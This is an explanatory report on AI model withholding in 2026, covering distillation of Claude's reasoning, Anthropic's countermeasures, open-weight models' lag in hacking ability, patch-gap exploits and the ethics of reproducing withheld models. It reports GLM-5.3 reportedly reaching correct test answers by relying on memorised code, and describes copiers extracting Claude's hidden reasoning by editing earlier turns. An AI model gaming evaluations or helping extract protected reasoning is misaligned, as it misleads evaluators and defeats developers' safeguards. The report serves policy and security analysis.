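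But according to Infobae's account of the September report, Z.AI tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. If that is right, Z.AI probably didn't reach this level by copying a Mythos-class Claude model. It may have combined weaker teacher models with a lot of its own training, or copied another company's model.

An experiment like DeepSeek's comparison with R1, training the same large model with and without the disputed data, could settle how much the copying helped. Only the accused companies can run it. Until they do, the most reasonable guess is that distillation gave their models particular skills sooner, such as coding with software tools, but contributed less to the models' overall strength.

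### Defences and what they cost

Anthropic first tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters used those routes most. Students and independent researchers now face more paperwork.

Developers also hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI kept most of o1's reasoning private from the start, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's because it feared distillation. A developer can show a summary instead, which helps users follow the answer but leaves out steps that a student model would learn from. Honest users then lose a way of finding where an answer went wrong, and researchers lose training material such as the Gemini reasoning that the s1 experiment depended on.

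Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which a customer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue its reasoning. Copiers found that they could get Claude to reveal the contents by editing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed. This check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other recent models.

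Honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten them or to change the available tools partway through. They now have to adapt their software or let the API discard the reasoning, and discarding it can make Claude use many more tokens. On some models, only the account that created a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it. If a researcher reruns an outside colleague's conversation on one of these models, Claude no longer has its earlier reasoning, and the results may differ.

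Traffic detection relies on patterns across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest copying. Anthropic combines this with classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning, and reports that they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases. If that is a rate per request, a million innocent requests could produce up to 1,000 wrongful blocks. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests. This makes repeated probing expensive, but innocent customers can also be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked.

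Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with a hidden safeguard, which sent requests that looked like distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web (2026). A researcher could have unknowingly tested Opus and published the results as Fable's. Anthropic apologised within days and conceded that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand users' probing, while a hidden one could launch quickly and catch fewer innocent people.

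On 12 October Anthropic reported that copiers were extracting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts and said it had turned away significant revenue. No independent auditor has checked these results. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so copiers switching to a method it misses would look like a further drop. KultureGeek points out that some copiers may have moved to other companies' models.

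The new measures mostly protect Claude's reasoning. Paying customers still need Claude's final answers, and a copier can train on those, though less efficiently. Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible while a company sells an API. A company could offer its best models only inside its own products, but he doubts any leading developer will give up its API soon. Copiers can also learn from open-weight models such as R1, which show all their reasoning, so hiding Claude's reasoning protects only the skills where Claude is still ahead.

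## How long withholding keeps a capability scarce

A developer that withholds a model mainly gains the time rivals need to rebuild it, distil it, or develop something equally good on their own. This lead time runs from when a capability appears in a restricted model to when it appears in one without the restriction. Its length depends on who is catching up. A company with thousands of chips may need only a few months, while a group with a million dollars may have to wait years before it can train a model as good. But the group's wait ends early if the company publishes its model's weights.

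### Until a well-funded rival catches up

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best open-weight and closed models on this index. Since January 2026, the open models have trailed by four months on average, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

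The four-month lag is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May. Each day's lag is the time since the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Because benchmark scores are noisy, Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index on many random resamples of the results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of them. When they required the open model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart, so it fits the six-month estimate better than the four-month one. The four-month estimate is still more useful to a defender who wants to be ready in time.

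When a developer withholds a model because it is good at hacking, open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters more than their lag on a general index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that lag at four to seven months for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

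The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, models attempted 70 short tasks five times each. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

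The second kind of test is a simulated network that a model has to break into by itself. The main one, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this network, so the headline range describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

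AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, and a model that stalls partway may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. It also warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

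Several other groups have measured the lag. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with older American models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Lyptus Research rated models by how long their hacking tasks would take a human, according to The Decoder. Epoch later built an index for cyber skills alone, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) applied it to Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3.

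| Source | Ability compared | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General | The best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | Cyber, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
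| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Cyber | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The two general measurements of GLM-5.2 differ by almost a factor of two, so the result depends a good deal on which tests are used. But all the figures are under a year.

Most of these lags start at a closed model's release, but the developer has the model before then. Edwards and Emberson note that the lags probably understate the gap whenever a company has a better model it hasn't released. Amodei's post dates Anthropic's first Mythos-class models to February, two months before Anthropic announced one.

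A rival that keeps its own weights closed can catch up sooner than the table suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was very close in hacking ability to an early version of Mythos Preview, but well behind the version that Project Glasswing's partners received. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, so the skill was no longer scarce among developers. Each company's safeguards kept it from the public.

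### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and British and American government testers examined it together before the company published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times.

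The gap was widest on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a description of each flaw and has to build an attack on it. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

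The security company Irregular found a similar pattern. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made real progress over GLM-5.2 at long attacks but produced no verified solutions on Irregular's hardest set of tests.

A month later, Z.AI seemed to have closed much of the remaining gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to withhold the weights for two more weeks. By Z.AI's own figures, the model beat Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of known flaws. Z.AI also reported that it trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models compared on ExploitBench.

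Anthropic agreed that GLM-5.3 was strong. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On this measure, Mythos Preview's lead lasted a little over four months if it ended when GLM-5.3 was announced, or nearly five if it ended when the weights were released, assuming Z.AI kept to its schedule.

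This is quicker than Epoch's June estimate implied. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. If so, closed models on that trend would have reached its level around November 2026, and open models, four to seven months behind them, between March and June 2027.

GLM-5.3 may have arrived early because Z.AI trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. A rival that concentrates on one skill can match a withheld model at that skill long before it matches the model's other skills. Distillation may also have helped, though how much is disputed.

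ExploitBench may also overstate GLM-5.3's capability. Lee and Barry's broader index places it six to seven months behind closed models. If that lag is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model is level with the closed models of early 2026, which came before Mythos Preview.

Irregular's tests of multistage attacks also suggest that open-weight models still trail Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it means GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most 23% of runs. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark, though the set of scenarios may have differed.

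Tests can also make models look better at finding new flaws than they are, because models remember code from training. Irregular tested models on flaws it had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it remembered. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, which is much easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular saw closed models do this too, so it may not much affect how GLM-5.3 compares with them.

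Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but its figures also reflect poorly on its own restriction, since they imply that it kept the capability scarce for less than five months. By late August, the public seems to have had a model that was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits from known flaws, but probably still some way behind it at carrying out a long attack alone.

### Until a small group can afford it

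A small group that wants to train an equivalent model has to wait for the cost to fall. Suppose that the original cost C, and that the cost of reaching the same ability falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it is:

C / g^t

The group can afford the model once this has fallen to its budget, B. Setting the two equal gives g^t = C/B, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the waiting time:

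t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

In an invented example, the original model cost $100 million and the group has $1 million, so the cost has to fall by a factor of 100 before the group can afford to reproduce it. For the poorer group in the table, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000.

| Yearly fall in cost, g | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
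| 6 | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The answer depends heavily on g, and even one well-documented case gives very different values. Karpathy's figure of 2.5 comes from the cost of matching GPT-2 over about seven years. But with his nanochat program, that cost fell from $73 to about $43 between 29 January and 9 March 2026. At that rate, g would be more than 100. The rate almost certainly couldn't last, because developers find the easy savings in a new project first.

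The seven-year figure is the better guide to a wait of several years because it averages over fast and slow periods. But it comes from a tiny model, and METR's warning about applying such results to models a thousand times larger still holds. Someone planning defences should assume a higher g than someone estimating the most likely date.

We can learn little about g from the prices companies charge for using a model. AISI found that some hacking tasks cost $0.28 each to solve with V4-Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, which was only five months older. This 45-fold difference reflects the companies' pricing and the design of their models, and DeepSeek still had to pay to train V4-Pro. But the low price matters to an attacker who wants to use the model rather than make one.

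The formula also leaves out changes in the group's budget. If B grows by a factor of h each year, the wait shortens to ln(C/B) / ln(g × h). If the budget doubles and costs fall threefold each year, the wait is 2.6 years, the same as with a fixed budget and g = 6.

A published training cost may exclude failed experiments and salaries, and a group with enough money may still lack the training data or anyone who knows how to run a thousand chips for a month. These obstacles would lengthen the wait before others reproduce a withheld model. However, a group that starts from an existing open-weight model pays only for the additional training.

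The largest omission is that a small group doesn't have to train a model if a rich company gives one away. In the invented example at g = 3, the group would wait 4.2 years to train its own model, but only six months if a rival published an equivalent by then. The group's actual wait is the shorter of the two, which for general-purpose language models has recently been the wait for a rival's release.

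The group then needs only the hardware to run the model, though a large model can still need a lot of it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At half a byte each, these would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a gaming computer's graphics card can hold, so most users would have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model.

Smaller models catch up later. According to a summary of an August 2025 study on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, someone with one good gaming computer would wait up to about a year for an ability that would take several years to train independently.

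Using such a model can be cheap. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.AI's model, public information about two flaws, one in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined the flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.AI's prices.

### Whether small open models already matched Mythos

Some security researchers argued that Mythos Preview never had a lead, at least in finding flaws. Stanislav Fort is chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he tested eight cheap or open-weight models on a bug that Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight detected it, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

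But AISLE had already done the hardest part of the search by giving each model only the function that contained the bug and explaining that it handled data from the network. Mythos Preview had started from the software's source code and had to work out where to look. Fort acknowledges this difference and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would do in a fully autonomous scan. His argument that a well-designed system would narrow the search in the same way before consulting a model is plausible, but his experiment didn't test it.

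The models also did much worse on a subtler flaw, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. Only gpt-oss-120b identified the whole problem. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD bug critical, rated the OpenBSD code secure.

After publication, a reader, Chase Brower, reported that one of the models still flagged a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the bug had been fixed. Fort then ran the flawed and repaired versions through the models, mostly three times each. The models found the bug in the flawed version every time. On the repaired version, only gpt-oss-120b was right in all three runs, while Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b were wrong in all three.

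This weakens the original result a great deal, because a model that always reports a vulnerability would also have scored eight out of eight. Somebody has to investigate each false alarm, which takes a lot of work in large programs with thousands of harmless functions. Fort, whose company sells systems that filter out such errors, concludes instead that the surrounding system has to do this filtering, which is reasonable.

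Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how well models find bugs when given more code to read. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file containing each bug and asked them to find the vulnerability. It ran every model eight times on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD bugs. Three models were closed (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classed the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source.

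None of the models gave a complete, correct answer for a whole file. On OpenBSD, Qwen did best, mentioning the right function in all eight runs but making it the main finding only once. Opus 4.6 missed the bug all eight times. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism twice, and the two open models never reported the right function as their main finding.

When given only the relevant FreeBSD function, the three closed models found the problem in every run and Qwen found it in seven of eight. Semgrep's text and tables disagree about DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's result on that test is best ignored. The models did better with the function than with the file, which supports Semgrep's main point that finding an unknown flaw is much harder than recognising one in code that someone has already picked out.

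The closed models also failed the whole-file test, so the test shows little about the gap between open and closed models. Semgrep didn't run Mythos Preview. The models it tested answered a simple request, whereas Anthropic let its model run code and test its guesses. Semgrep also found that models did better when an ordinary program first picked out suspicious code, but it sells such programs and so has a commercial interest in that result.

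A third security company, Hacktron, had eight models search the whole code of Fider, a small web application, for 15 bugs that its maintainers had recently fixed. The fixes came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, concludes that open-weight models still narrowly trailed the best closed ones. Fider is far simpler than a browser or an operating system, and Hacktron used its own search system throughout.

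Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was better at both finding and exploiting flaws, but Epoch AI found strong public evidence only for the claim about exploiting them. Project Glasswing's partners found many flaws, but Anthropic gave them a lot of free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had reportedly already searched, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

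AISLE's models also fell short at exploitation. The FreeBSD bug let an attacker insert only about 300 bytes at a time, too few for the attack Anthropic described, so Mythos Preview split the attack over 15 requests. None of AISLE's models produced this solution when Fort asked them how to get around the limit. Several produced other approaches, but Fort never ran them, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

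Cheap models could therefore already recognise many flaws in April when pointed to the right code. The ability to turn a flaw into a reliable attack was scarcer until around the arrival of GLM-5.3. Anthropic's restriction probably did more to delay attacks than to keep the flaws hidden.

### What defenders did with the time

A lead helps only if defenders fix flaws before it runs out. Anthropic's best-known figure for Project Glasswing, more than 10,000 serious flaws, is the number its partners found, not the number they fixed.

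The clearest evidence of repairs comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the change. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes it to more capable models and to Mozilla's better methods of directing them and filtering their output. Mozilla was also improving before it had Mythos. Anthropic reports that the older Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February, more than all sources combined had reported in any single month of 2025. Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148.

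Evidence from other organisations is less direct. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations entered in the standard public register. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. An entry shows that someone found and disclosed a flaw, but not that users have installed a fix. The increase reflects higher spending as well as a better model.

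Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". This is more plausible for a browser maker with a large security team and automatic updates than for a hospital. The browser maker can find a bug, write the fix and deliver it itself, while the hospital has to wait for its suppliers and then find a time to shut down its machines.

Repairing open-source software also creates a danger. The developers usually publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Turning a fix into an attack used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches on its own. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public.

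By October anyone could do something similar with downloaded weights. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. They succeeded for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would have had to click only once.

Withholding Mythos Preview therefore most helped organisations that wrote and installed their fixes before late August. Flaws that Mozilla fixed in April were gone from most up-to-date copies of Firefox by then. An organisation that delays updates by six months was still running the old version when GLM-5.3's weights came out, and attackers could already study the corrected code, which was public.

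## The security case for and against reproduction

A group that can rebuild a withheld model must decide whether to do so, and then whether to publish the weights. Supporters of publishing say that the model will spread anyway, that defenders need it, that outsiders must be able to check the developer's claims, and that secrecy gives a few companies too much power. Critics answer that publishing takes away the time defenders would have had to prepare, that a published copy cannot be recalled, and that publishing makes it harder to withhold a more dangerous model later.

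### "Somebody else will build it"

The Brown University students behind OpenGPT-2 (Gokaslan and colleagues) thought OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to replicate. They had just replicated much of it as beginners, and concluded that a very large number of interested parties could do the same. Zellers, Holtzman, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), who built the fake-news model Grover, estimated in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that an adversary would need about $10,000 to collect the text and $25,000 to train Grover's largest version.

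The volunteer group EleutherAI applied the argument to bigger models. To explain why it releases them, it listed six that well-funded organisations had already built. It also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage. If those actors can pay for their own models, withholding a model inconveniences everyone except them.

The governance researchers Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, object that this looks only at the strongest attackers. A state laboratory gains little from a publication because it could do the work itself, and someone who can't follow the instructions gains nothing. The people who gain most are in between, able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what a group publishes:

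- A scientific insight helps capable teams that had nearly reached it themselves.
- Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones can write their own from the paper.
- Weights help people who can't afford the training.

A reproduction mostly adds code and weights, so it helps weaker and poorer attackers. That may not matter much for propaganda, if states do most of the harm, but it matters far more in biology, where one of the main fears is a small group that could never train a large model.

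Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that another research group would publish soon anyway. If every group reasons like this, they all publish, and the prediction comes true because they believed it. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a good rule for a small community whose members influence one another, like language-model researchers in 2019, but it is less convincing when a rival will publish regardless.

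### What detectors need

Zellers and colleagues tested how well Grover could recognise machine-written news by training several detectors on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles. Each detector then classified new articles as human-written or machine-written, a task in which guessing would have been right half the time.

| Detector built from | Parameters | Accuracy on the largest Grover's articles |
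|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT (a Google model for analysing text) | 340 million | 68.0% |

Grover's developers wrote that releasing generators was "critical" because Grover was the best detector of its own text, and that keeping generators private would leave people with little recourse. They first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked for it, then published it several months later.

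The numbers support a weaker conclusion. A Grover the same size as GPT-2 was only about nine points ahead of the GPT-2 detector, so more than half of the largest Grover's advantage came from its size. Defenders could also make substantial gains using a weaker generator. When a detector had only a few of the largest Grover's articles to learn from, adding text from the next size down raised its accuracy from about 50% to about 78%. A developer can publish sample text without publishing weights, as OpenAI did in May 2019.

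Zellers and colleagues also reported that a Grover detector was 96% accurate on articles from the largest GPT-2 model. But the Middlebury researchers found that Grover missed most of the propaganda written by their fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. Defenders therefore need to study what a model writes after someone has altered it, which a few approved laboratories can do.

Attackers can also use a public detector. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a later test by the Grover team in which articles that got past the detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. A team also cannot easily publish only the detector, because a strong detector of this kind is also a strong generator, as the project page for *Grover* (2019) acknowledges.

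In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that reviewers could study the code of a smaller model and vote on whether its authors should publish the full weights. He admitted the idea was only a sketch, but it would at least take the decision away from the people who most want credit for the model.

### Outside checks and concentrated power

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release is asking the public to trust its judgment. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the US Senate that the group's founders felt OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-3 had held back research on the abilities, failures and biases of such models. By training their own models, they could study these questions without OpenAI's permission.

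A reproduction lets outsiders examine only the copy, which may differ from the original. Leahy's rebuilt GPT-2 performed worse than the smallest version OpenAI had released, so anyone who judged the withheld model by it would have thought OpenAI was being far too cautious. Copies are better for studying what models of a given kind have in common. To check a claim about one model, an outside tester needs access to that model, which the British and American government institutes now sometimes get. But the developer usually decides who may test and for how long. An open copy avoids these restrictions.

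The argument about power is harder to answer on security grounds. EleutherAI aims to ensure that the study of these models "is not restricted to a handful of companies". In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral on open weights, says he thinks they could determine whether people enter a future built on AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". His reason is that an open model can belong to its user, while a company can change or withdraw a hosted one.

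Reproduction spreads power less evenly than this suggests, since only people with expensive hardware can run the largest models. It also does nothing about a government that trains a powerful model in secret. These limits reduce the benefit but don't eliminate it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave such benefits out of their framework, so a release could make misuse worse and still be worthwhile because it helps competition, science or political freedom.

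### What a published copy costs

The simplest argument against publishing is that it shortens defenders' lead time. Mythos Preview's partners had less than five months before an open-weight model nearly matched it at building exploits, and an earlier copy would have left more of their repairs unfinished. Even a poor copy can shorten that lead. In his *Addendum*, Leahy guessed that someone could build a better model with much less computing by starting from his weak one.

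Nobody can recall published weights, and a few students or volunteers can do even less than a large company to look for misuse or help its victims.

Critics also worry about the precedent. If outsiders override every developer that delays a release for safety reasons, developers will stop delaying. A norm of delaying may do little for a model like GPT-2, but it could matter for a later model that is dangerous. This argument changed Leahy's mind.

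### Leahy's decision

In June 2019 Leahy, who still believed he had matched GPT-2, announced that he would publish his 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July. He explained why in an essay of about 11,000 words, arguing among other things that the release might help people deal with online misinformation. He asked readers to persuade him that he was wrong, and later said he had read every reply.

Many people supported him, perhaps most of those who wrote. Three OpenAI employees talked with him for about an hour. He learned that the company had debated its decision more than its announcement suggested, but he still wasn't convinced that he should hold the model back.

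Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then persuaded Leahy with an argument that didn't depend on how dangerous GPT-2 was. Shlegeris argued that somebody will eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers need accepted safety norms before then. Leahy came to think that researchers should be able to postpone a release without ridicule or damage to their careers, even if their fears turn out to be mistaken. Six days after his first essay, he announced that he would not publish his model, though he still stood by most of what he had written.

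Critics pointed out that Leahy gave up very little by withholding a model weaker than one already available, and one called the gesture purely symbolic. Leahy replied that his main argument didn't depend on the model's strength, and that publishing the model would undermine his message. He had also consulted people instead of simply uploading the file, which is probably a more useful precedent than withholding the model.

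The norm was weak from the start. The Brown students published OpenGPT-2 that August, and in July 2020 Leahy himself co-founded EleutherAI to rebuild GPT-3. He told VentureBeat that convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper "whether we release a model or not". He also wanted to give academics access and do safety research outside the big companies. Rebuilding GPT-3 is compatible with the norm if the norm protects only a temporary safety delay, since OpenAI was keeping the model's weights indefinitely and selling access. But it shows how easily people can disagree about when the norm applies.

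### The unilateralist's curse

Leahy's case illustrates a general problem, which is that when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

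Suppose that ten groups can each rebuild a model, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. The groups judge this independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%. In general, for N groups that each have a chance p of making the mistake:

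P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Each group's chance of publishing wrongly | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

To keep the overall risk at 10% with ten groups, each group would have to be wrong only about 1% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from how bad the release would be. They write its true value as V*, which is negative for a harmful release, and assume that each group's estimate is V* plus a random error. A group that is neither selfish nor reckless will still publish wrongly if its error is large enough to make a negative value look positive. If F(x) is the chance that the error is at most x, then p = 1 − F(−V*). With normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and a V* of −1, p is about 16%, so with four groups the overall risk is about 50%. Mildly harmful releases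 are therefore very likely, while disastrous ones are less likely because they require a bigger mistake.

The 65% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. AI researchers read the same papers and argue with the same people, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the risk would be only 10%. The real figure is probably in between, and nobody has measured it.

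Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. Groups can share their evidence and reasoning, as Leahy did. A group that can't do this can ask what it would believe if it knew that all the others had decided against publishing. In a version of their model where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a group with one counterpart should act only if its estimate of the value is above 0.54. With three counterparts, the threshold rises to 1. A group can also keep its own opinion but let a majority or an institution decide, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Leahy did almost this, although he deferred to an argument about norms rather than to a majority or an institution, and most of his correspondents may have been on his side.

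A vote among the groups able to publish could also be biased. People who think a reproduction is a bad idea tend not to build one, so most voters would be enthusiasts. Bostrom and colleagues discuss including people the decision would affect, but don't settle who should vote.

### Withholding wrongly

A lone developer can also be wrong to withhold a model. If nobody else can build it, the decision works as a veto, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that one party's mistaken veto can block a beneficial action.

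Now suppose that publishing would do more good than harm, and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. A lone developer would wrongly withhold the model 10% of the time. If ten independent groups could publish, the model would stay private only if all ten were wrong, which would happen once in ten billion cases. Reproduction almost eliminates wrongful withholding, but it raises the chance of wrongful publication from 10% to 65%.

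Whether it is worse to wrongly publish a model or to wrongly withhold it depends on the model. Only publication is irreversible, so caution makes sense when the possible harm is very large, but for a model like GPT-2 the two mistakes were probably closer in severity.

Under the same assumptions, a majority vote among the ten would do much better than either arrangement, with an error rate below one in 500 in either direction. But competing developers don't hold binding votes on one another's models, and a company that expected to lose would have good reason not to take part.

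Another objection to deferring to the majority is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the dissidents who turned out to be right and forget the others. They also accept that a community shouldn't become more deferential if it already defers too much.

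### When the harm can be patched

In 2019 both sides borrowed an analogy from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", security researchers' usual practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students behind OpenGPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that security researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

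Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy with disclosing software flaws is misleading for much of AI research. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because somebody can write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also had a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. These conditions often don't hold outside software security.

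| | Software flaw | Faked voice or text | Dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Only partly, through detectors and suspicion | Not always; HIV still has no vaccine |
| Who has to adopt it? | The maker, which can often update users automatically | Almost everybody who answers a phone or reads the news | Health services and the public |
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often | Some states probably would; poorer groups less often | Less often, since a scientific discovery is harder to make |

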